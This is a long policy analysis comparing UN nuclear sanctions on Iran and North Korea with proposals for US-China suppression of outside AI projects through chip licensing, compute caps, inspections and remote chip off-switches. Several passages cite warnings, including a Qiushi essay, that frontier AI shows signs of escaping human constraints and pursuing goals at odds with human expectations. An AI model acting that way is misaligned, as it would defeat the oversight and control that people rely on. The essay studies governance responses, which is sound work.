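There is no pre-sanctions trend in large-scale enrichment to compare with, because Iran began installing centrifuges in its main plant in February 2007, two months after resolution 1737 imposed the first sanctions. All the figures up to 2016 come from years when Iran was under UN sanctions.

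Iran's own plans offer a rough benchmark. It had designed one hall at Natanz for about 23,600 centrifuges, and Iranian state media reported in 2009 that the country aimed for a total of 50,000. In early 2012, after five years, 8,828 were running at the main plant, or 37% of what that hall could hold. Sanctions may explain some of the shortfall, but governments often announce more than they can build, and the IR-1 centrifuge's high failure rate would have slowed Iran anyway.

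In early 2012, Iran's two main plants held empty casings for another 8,265 centrifuges. Iran may have been short of the parts that go inside them, or it may have been preparing the halls in advance. It had filled most of the casings by late 2013, so any shortage lasted less than two years.

### Sabotage, killings and Iran's own choices

Iran's enemies also attacked the programme directly during the years of UN sanctions. Most investigators attribute the Stuxnet computer worm to the United States and Israel, and Iran blames Israel for the killings of its scientists.

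| Event | Damage | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet attack on Natanz, 2009–2010 | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges | Its output of enriched uranium kept rising |
| Killings of four people linked to the programme, 2010–2012 | Hard to measure | It went on installing centrifuges |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, head of the former weapons programme, November 2020 | Hard to measure | Within days, parliament ordered 20% enrichment and limits on inspections |
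| Explosion that cut power at Natanz, April 2021 | An unknown number of centrifuges | It began enriching to 60% within a week |

Sabotage could therefore explain some of the slow growth that the panel noticed before 2012. Sanctions and sabotage can also reinforce each other, because a broken centrifuge sets a programme back further if its replacement needs a part that is hard to import. After 2020, however, attacks seem to have given Iran's leaders a reason to go faster. Parliament was already considering its law when Fakhrizadeh was killed, and his death helped it pass.

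Iran's leaders also sometimes held back when they could have gone further. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in late 2003, three years before any UN sanctions. Iran's lack of a bomb is therefore not evidence that sanctions worked, although the sanctions may have given its leaders a reason not to restart the programme.

In late 2013, about half of Iran's installed centrifuges were idle. Iran had also turned some of its uranium enriched to 20% into reactor fuel, which is harder to use in a weapon. The UN panel thought this might be partly an attempt to calm other governments, though it also demonstrated technical progress. A shortage of imported parts does not explain either decision very well, since the centrifuges were already in place and making the fuel took skill.

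### The deal did more than the import limits

Iran's nuclear programme shrank most under an agreement, the JCPOA. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium, and the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb rose from a few months to at least a year. IAEA inspectors verified Iran's compliance from January 2016 until May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal.

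Economic sanctions helped slow the programme in part, since they helped bring Iran to the talks. That effect depended on Iran's leaders agreeing to limits, whereas seizing a shipment of carbon fibre slows engineering work even without their agreement.

The years after 2018 support that distinction. American sanctions again badly damaged Iran's economy, but Iran was no longer getting the relief it had been promised. It began dropping its commitments in May 2019 and had dropped them all by February 2021. By June 2025 it had 49 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. American pressure seems to have helped cause this growth, because Iran had kept to the limits for three years and gave the lost relief as its reason for abandoning them.

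During these years, resolution 2231 still required the Council's approval for many nuclear sales to Iran, so economic sanctions were not the only constraint on its nuclear programme. Advanced centrifuges spread despite these controls, which means Iran either evaded them, used old stocks or had learned to make what it needed.

The knowledge Iran gained in those years also limited what a revived deal could achieve. American officials said that returning to the JCPOA's limits would have lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb, but to less than a year, because Iran now knew how to run better centrifuges.

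### What the strikes destroyed, and what nobody can see

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Estimates of the damage varied widely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by "many years", and the Pentagon said one to two years. Unnamed officials told CNN that the enriched uranium had survived and the centrifuges were largely intact.

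American intelligence later estimated a much smaller setback. Before the strikes it thought Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and afterwards a year, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). The renewed war of 2026 had not changed that estimate by May. The setback looks small partly because the estimate covers building a bomb as well as making the material for it, and destroying an enrichment plant does little to slow the design of an explosive device.

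*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the JCPOA, argues that the strikes set back the nuclear threat more than diplomacy ever had, at least temporarily. As far as anyone knows, the strikes stopped enrichment, which the JCPOA never did. Iranian officials say the damage stopped it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and American officials agree that it has not resumed. But the JCPOA removed most of Iran's enriched uranium from the country under inspection, while the strikes left the uranium in Iran and ended its inspection.

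The most dangerous part of that stock is the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. By the IAEA's standard measure, it would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that its enriched uranium was under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it. The IAEA believes that much of the 60% material is in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around a tunnel entrance there, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

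Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" that Iran still had not let it inspect the plant. The IAEA also said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran's declaration said only that it intended to set up the plant, so the site may hold no working centrifuges.

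Iran says inspection talks cannot go ahead while President Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Its fear of another attack is reasonable, but its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections for that reason. Since June 2025 Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors were last at the Bushehr power station in September 2026. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran at the IAEA's board to let inspections resume at the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

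The gap in the evidence began well before the strikes. IAEA inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran removed the agency's JCPOA cameras and other monitoring equipment. From then on the IAEA could count the centrifuges in declared plants but not those in storage, and it says it can never fully reconstruct what Iran made. The figure of "over 20,000" centrifuges for June 2025 is therefore a minimum, and the unknown number of spares matters a great deal for how quickly Iran could rebuild.

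The effect of the sanctions that returned in September 2025 cannot yet be judged. Inspectors had lost access to the enrichment plants three months earlier, so there are no measurements of the damaged programme from before or after the sanctions returned. The restored UN panel also never had any members who could trace Iran's purchases. If inspectors return and find that Iran has rebuilt nothing, they will still have to work out whether the cause was a lack of imported parts, the bomb damage or fear of another attack.

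## What would joint suppression of outside AI projects require of the great powers?

UN import limits seem to have delayed Iran most while its engineers still needed foreign parts. Some proposals for controlling AI would act at the same stage by keeping advanced chips from outside AI projects. An outside project is an effort to build advanced AI by a state, firm or group that has not joined an agreement among the leading powers. The milder proposals would leave the United States and China free to compete, and would require them only to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states. Under the more ambitious proposals, both powers would stop their own most advanced work and make everyone else stop too.

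### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the milder proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, and to keep the chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its location by timing signals from several known locations, accurately enough to identify the country, and it could shut down if someone had moved it without permission. Governments would also agree to forbid the public release of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a file once it is public.

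"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a treaty to halt AI development in the United States and China would be "toothless" without verification, and predicts that each power will instead restrain the other by threatening to sabotage its projects. But it also predicts that China will see reason to guard its own chips, just as the United States saw reason to help Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

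That comparison overlooks the fact that Beijing would be helping to run a system that also holds back its own companies. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China. China had less to give up under the North Korea sanctions, which were not aimed at it, and it still enforced them unevenly.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

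Their draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The chip limit supports the training limits, because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

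One estimate is that if only the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two powers would have to stop outsiders as well. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the proposed agreement by consensus, and either member could veto its technical staff's decisions.

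### Papers and talks in 2026

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposals of 2026 mostly focus on verification. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that Washington and Beijing start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would also stop the spread of models that could do banned research themselves. One rule it floats would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data.

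*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. It finds that each country would still have a reason to advance in secret. A deal works only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

Neither government has come close to adopting such a plan. The closest official statement seems to be from May 2026, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks with China would seek ways "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Nonstate actors include terrorists and criminals but not other countries. In the same interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, Lawder reported for Reuters.

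In September Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but nobody had said which incidents would count when Berkowitz (2026) wrote *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "AI". The negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that people should take part in major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As announced, none of these agreements limits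 what either country, or anyone else, may build.

### Six tasks and their precedents

| Task | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Counterpart in the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the banned activity | Unlicensed chip transfers; release of virologist-level models | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Enrichment, missile launches, coal exports |
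| Count | Licences and chips that report their location | A register of chip clusters, updated every 90 days | Suppliers' reports of fuel deliveries |
| Inspect | Visits to buyers; cameras in data centres | Permanent monitoring, plus short-notice inspections if both powers agree | IAEA inspectors in Iran; no outside inspectors in Chinese ports |
| Decide that someone broke the rules | Each country's own authorities | The two powers, by consensus | Sanctions committees, by consensus |
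| Punish | Fines, prosecution, no more chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Blacklists, secondary sanctions, strikes on Iran |
| Deal with countries that refuse to join | No chips for pariah states | No chips or chipmaking machines; force as a last resort | Chapter VII, which binds every UN member |

The two powers could probably agree on a definition, but rivals can share a stated goal long after they stop enforcing it together. In May 2026 Washington said that it and Beijing had confirmed their "shared goal" of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons, Commersant reported. Yet China had let in thousands of new North Korean workers over the previous year.

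Keeping the definition up to date would be harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If their ban on research failed to stop this, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The head of the technical staff could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. A power that wanted a looser limit could let the change lapse by withholding its approval, much as Russia ended the Panel of Experts by vetoing its renewal.

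Counting would work best for the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site with 10,000 H100s as detectable by outsiders, but that figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable size. Scher and colleagues think it may become quite difficult to find fewer than 100 chips. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend on local police, tax offices and sales records. A government protecting a project could withhold those records and then complain that the evidence was thin, as China and Russia did over smuggled fuel.

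The need for consensus causes more trouble at the next two steps, inspecting a country and finding it in breach. Under the draft, the United States and China must both approve a short-notice inspection, and the inspected country must accept the inspectors. Both powers must also agree that a breach took place. Either could therefore protect an ally without leaving the agreement or breaking its rules. China and Russia have already used similar powers in UN sanctions. They apparently rejected the candidates for the Iran panel, and they stopped the North Korea committee from declaring that the fuel cap had been broken.

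This evidence suggests that the Security Council would act against AI projects that neither power cared about and fail to agree on the rest. It still unanimously renews the mandate of its experts on Al-Shabaab, because no permanent member protects that group. Joint action against terrorists who want AI chips is therefore plausible, but action against pariah states is much less so, since two great powers back even a small one, North Korea.

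An outside country would also have no treaty obligation to admit inspectors. The Security Council could order it to, but Russia, Britain or France could veto the order. The draft leaves open who else might join the Executive Council. Russia could block action from within if it joined, or, if it stayed out, host or supply a banned project and veto any UN response.

The draft would let any member act on credible evidence, by sabotage or, as a last resort, by military force, without the council's prior approval. The other members would promise not to retaliate. China and Russia spent years keeping that kind of permission out of the sanctions resolutions, so Beijing would probably try to remove this clause first. Washington might not want it either, because it would also cover a Chinese strike on an American data centre.

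Countries that refused to join would get no chips, which is a strong reason to join if every supplier enforces the cutoff. But suppliers also want to keep their customers. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. There is no sign that any of them plans a banned project, but China would have a commercial reason to ask for exemptions, as Russia did for its reactor at Bushehr.

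### An ally with a banned project

Suppose a great power is at war, and a smaller ally runs a banned AI project on chips that the power supplies. The project's models guide the power's drones better than anything the power can make itself. The power cuts off the chips only if H × r + P > G, according to the enforcement condition.

The numbers here are invented. The power expects harm of 200 if nobody restrains the project, perhaps because the ally might lose control of its AI. Cutting off the chips would remove only 30% of that harm, since the ally can buy some elsewhere. Chip sales are worth 15 to the power, and during the war the drone models are worth another 90. The penalty is 10 in peacetime but 5 in wartime, because other countries have already imposed most of the sanctions they could.

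| Situation | Harm prevented (H × r) | Penalty (P) | Total | Gain (G) | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 10 | 70 | 15 | Yes |
| War | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 5 | 65 | 105 | No |
| War, with a larger penalty | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 30 | 90 | 105 | No |
| War, with twice the fear | 400 × 0.3 = 120 | 5 | 125 | 105 | Yes |
| War, with twice the fear but chips easy to buy elsewhere | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 5 | 45 | 105 | No |
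| War, with other chip sources mostly closed | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 5 | 125 | 105 | Yes |
| War, with a good substitute for the drone models | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 5 | 65 | 35 | Yes |

Penalties alone would have to rise from 5 to more than 45. Closing the ally's other sources of chips works because the power's own decision then affects whether the ally gets them. If someone else will sell the chips anyway, a power that refuses to sell gives up its drone models and prevents very little.

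Offering a substitute for the drone models has the best precedent. Before the 2010 vote on Iran, Washington sought extra Gulf oil for China. The AI draft leaves some room for the same approach because it allows research on narrow applications, and the power might build its own drone software under those rules. Its enemies would have to accept this, even though the software would be used against them. The approach would also fail if the banned models were far better than anything the rules allowed. Russia, for comparison, still relies on North Korean shells even though it has reportedly tripled its output of explosives.

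### How well do the proponents' answers hold up?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to move them. But China supported sanctions in 2017 partly because it feared an American attack, and it stopped supporting new ones after that danger passed. Fear will keep a power enforcing the agreement only if it lasts and is fear of the outside AI project itself. The power must also believe that its own enforcement makes a difference, as the fifth row of the table shows.

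Great powers that fear AI also fear losing to a rival. After the September summit, analysts said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI posed a shared risk to the two countries but that competition loomed. A power that worries mainly about falling behind may come to see an ally's banned project as insurance, which gives it more reason to protect the project.

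Automatic penalties are a better answer. Scher and colleagues suggest making chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing permission, or installing switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. Snapback could restore sanctions on Iran without Chinese or Russian votes, but it still needed customs officers and banks to enforce them, which a locked chip does not.

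Secure chip locks would have to be developed first, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take two to five years. They also note that China already makes some notable AI chips of its own. A power at war would have good reason to refuse a lock that its enemy could use to shut down its chips. China and Russia accepted snapback only for sanctions they had already voted for, and only for ten years. That precedent suggests starting with chips sold to third countries. These chips would stop working unless both powers renewed them, so neither power alone could keep an ally's project running, at least on chips with the lock.

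Proponents also want verification that no single power can end. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own monitoring, and the technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both countries. A veto like the one Russia used to end the UN panel could not stop American or Chinese satellites. The MSMT shows that monitoring outside the UN can survive a veto, but it has published detailed evidence of sanctions violations for more than a year without getting Russia to stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address this problem, since its analysis ends when someone detects a violation.

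A power can also stop accepting inspections it once agreed to. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of Russia, which accused the United States of breaking the last nuclear arms treaty between them and suspended its own participation before the treaty expired. The draft AI agreement is meant to deter withdrawal by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. But North Korea kept its reactor when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is hard to see who would collect the chips if China or the United States left.

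## Where does the comparison with AI projects fail?

The cases of North Korea and Iran could lead a forecaster to overestimate or underestimate how hard it is to suppress outside AI projects. These projects look harder to suppress than nuclear programmes because people can copy an AI model in hours, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test but not a training run. But they could also be easier to suppress, because nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies and most of the likely projects have no army to protect them.

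### Models that anyone can copy

Nuclear technology spreads much more slowly than a trained AI model can. A model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Developers of open-weight models publish that file, so anyone can download the finished product. Iran, by contrast, needed 14 years to get from the designs of an advanced centrifuge to its first installed machines.

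Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, which customers can use but not download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months. For hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

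The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the secret tests are probably the fairer measure. Most of these comparisons also measure from the date a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may have had it for some time already.

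Even ten months is short by the standards of the Security Council. The IAEA took 26 months to report Iran to the Council after finding that it had broken its obligations. If free models lag ten months behind those of leading AI companies, any ability the companies were selling at the start of such a delay would have been free to download for the last 16 months.

Copying therefore makes suppression much harder, but two governments could still stop most new releases of the strongest open weights, because the companies that publish them are in China and the United States. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An outside project that downloaded a model would also still need a large number of chips to train a better one.

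### Civilian uses and missing inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries without the bomb a fairly simple exchange because enriched uranium has one big civilian use, generating electricity. AI has many civilian uses. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A ban on the largest training runs wouldn't affect either, but a broad chip embargo might, and governments would demand exemptions, much as China did for North Korean coal. Those exemptions would be as hard to police as the one for coal, because outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is computing.

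AI projects are also harder to detect. Other countries could detect North Korea's nuclear tests, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. A dispute over AI would look more like the one over Iran, where governments could argue about what the country was actually doing.

Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of a large data centre, even in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a data centre running models for customers looks much like one training a banned model.

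Inspectors could enter Iran's nuclear sites and weigh the uranium, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The IAEA existed for 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and had decades of practice before it went to Natanz. A World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in 2026, but an essay welcoming it that November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, described no inspections. The essay called the existing rules fragmented and weakly enforced, and said technical standards can take years to negotiate.

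### Few chipmakers and many smugglers

The concentration of chips is the strongest reason to expect AI projects to be easier to suppress than nuclear programs. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

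Sanctions on North Korea could hardly work without China. But China supplies so few of the world's AI chips that the United States and its allies could cut off a third country's supply largely on their own, as long as Chinese companies did not resell their own chips. China matters more for open-weight models, where it leads.

The United States has not kept its own chips from reaching China. It has banned sales of the most advanced ones there since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

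Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, and separately multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each might sell. The first method starts from about 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases. Most of these are allegations that no court has yet tested, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling they represent. Before any discount for false allegations, the total would be about 350,000 if the known cases are 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they are 10%. The result depends on the assumed detection rate as heavily as estimates of North Korea's fuel imports depended on how full the tankers were assumed to be.

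Trade records give investigators a check they never had for North Korea. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Clerical errors can cause such gaps, but probably not one as large as $3.2 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's inspectors counted about 86,000 at its sites. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". AP reports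 that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is investigating (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Small leaks of chips could be enough for an outside project. In one case, smugglers allegedly diverted about 5,600 H100s. By the arithmetic behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, that many chips could finish a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in roughly two days.

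Still, the smuggling figures probably overstate how many chips would leak under a joint agreement. The current buyers are in China, where dealers can legally sell the chips in the open. Under a joint agreement, a project in a small country would face Chinese as well as American customs officers, and if it were hiding its purchases from both countries, it could hardly order thousands of chips from dealers who advertise online. This assumes that China would enforce the ban, which its handling of North Korean coal gives some reason to doubt.

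The United States is using chip controls against China, the country it would need as a partner. In the week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Analysts told CNA that the new curbs could strain the US-China truce.

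### Projects without an army

Long before it had a bomb, North Korea could shell Seoul in response to an attack, and that did much to protect its nuclear programme. An AI company in a small neutral country has no comparable deterrent, so the great powers could threaten it more credibly or have its government use the police to shut it down. Most outside projects would therefore be easier to suppress than North Korea's programme. The exceptions are projects that Russia or another nuclear power runs or protects, which would be the hardest cases anyway.

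Force may also achieve less against an AI project than against a nuclear programme. The strikes on Iran stopped enrichment but apparently left much of the uranium intact in tunnels. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, but the project's staff could keep a copy of the model on a few disks in another country.

### Do Beijing and Washington share the fear?

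China's support for new sanctions on North Korea faded along with the danger of an American attack. By contrast, an AI that escaped human control could harm the enforcing powers directly. If both governments believed this, the harm in the enforcement condition (H) would be larger and would not depend on American threats.

Some people in Beijing do take the idea seriously. The November essay in *Qiushi* says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. China's official safety framework of September 2026 also names loss of control as a risk, as the policy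 specialist Nicolas Miailhe told the Chinese press (Zhang, 2026, *米埃勒*).

The *Qiushi* essay's conclusions hardly fit a plan for joint suppression. It attacks unilateral export controls and "small circles" of countries that bypass the UN, and it asks for more computing power for poorer countries. It suggests that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It does not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

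Two months earlier China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his chief worries were deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyberattacks. His list may be a better guide to how China would enforce an agreement, since he runs one of the agencies that would have to enforce it.

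Washington's signals are just as mixed. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, Euronews reported. A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way fears China, its fellow enforcer, at least as much as any outsider.

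Chinese and American fears about AI overlap most on crime. *Qiushi* describes criminals using AI in 2026 to attack water and power systems in several cities, and Bessent wants to keep advanced models from nonstate actors. This shared concern is enough for the two governments to cooperate against hackers and terrorists, but it gives neither much reason to shut down a friendly country's laboratory.

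### The countries that never started

North Korea and Iran are a biased sample for judging sanctions. Both went ahead with their nuclear programs despite the risk of punishment, and a count of sanctions cases leaves out any country that considered a bomb but gave up because of the likely penalty. Social scientists call this a selection effect.

| | No threat of sanctions | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
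| Countries that want a bomb | 20 | 20 |
| Countries that start a programme | 20 | 5 |
| Programmes that sanctions later stop | 0 | 1 |
| Programmes that continue | 20 | 4 |

The threat of sanctions and the sanctions themselves would together have prevented 16 of 20 programmes, but someone who studied only the five sanctioned programmes would report that sanctions work 20% of the time.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) supports this argument with data. From the late 1970s Congress required the United States to punish countries that pursued nuclear weapons, which made the threat credible. If the threat worked, countries that depended heavily on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programmes after that. Miller tested this prediction statistically on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and also examined the record of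 American sanctions and the history of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

Countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, and Miller concluded that deterrence explains much of the worldwide decline in new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple afterwards (Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*). Sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed. The exceptions were countries that depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, according to case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan in Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014).

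One objection is that countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection, so they have less need of a bomb. The comparison over time partly addresses this, because South Korea and Taiwan already had American protection when they started their programmes. But in the same years most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1975 the main nuclear exporters coordinated their controls, which made a programme harder to equip as well as riskier. Only a couple of new programmes began after 1980, so reclassifying one or two countries could noticeably change the result.

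Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject mostly found his evidence convincing. One doubted that the policy would last, because Trump's exit from the Iran deal showed how tempting it is to abandon a predecessor's commitments (ISSF). A threat deters a country only if it can expect to escape punishment by giving in. Miller (2019) has since urged Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and to put non-proliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country.

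The United States has sometimes put other interests ahead of non-proliferation. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then restored it in 1981 because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan later built nuclear weapons. Russia's later purchases of North Korean shells follow the same pattern, in which a war makes a country that is breaking the rules more valuable as a partner.

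Miller's finding is encouraging for AI controls in one respect, because most countries depend on American chips even more than South Korea once depended on American trade. A credible threat to withhold chips could deter many governments and companies without anyone ever counting them. That threat would be unilateral, however. Miller credits American pressure and says little about whether the Security Council's unity added anything.

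Deterring most AI projects may also not be enough. A couple of new nuclear programmes in several decades is a good record, since the world has so far lived with a few more nuclear states. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, though, one project could be too many. Suppose threats have a 90% chance of deterring each of 20 possible projects, and each project decides independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 99% chance of deterring each project, it would still be 18%.

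### Would export controls be a better precedent?

Controls on chipmaking machines resemble the AI proposals more than sanctions on coal or oil do. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines, and the Netherlands has not let it sell them to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting some older equipment as well.

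Export controls on chipmaking machines seem to have held much better than those on chips. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's technicians to keep it running, whereas a smuggler can move chips by the crate. Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips on older machines, but only in modest numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips, which other export controls restrict. The precedent suggests that governments should control the machines first, then the chips.

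It shows little about cooperation between rivals, because the three governments are allies and China is their target. It may even make joint suppression harder later, because Beijing's consent becomes more necessary as Chinese factories succeed. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply.

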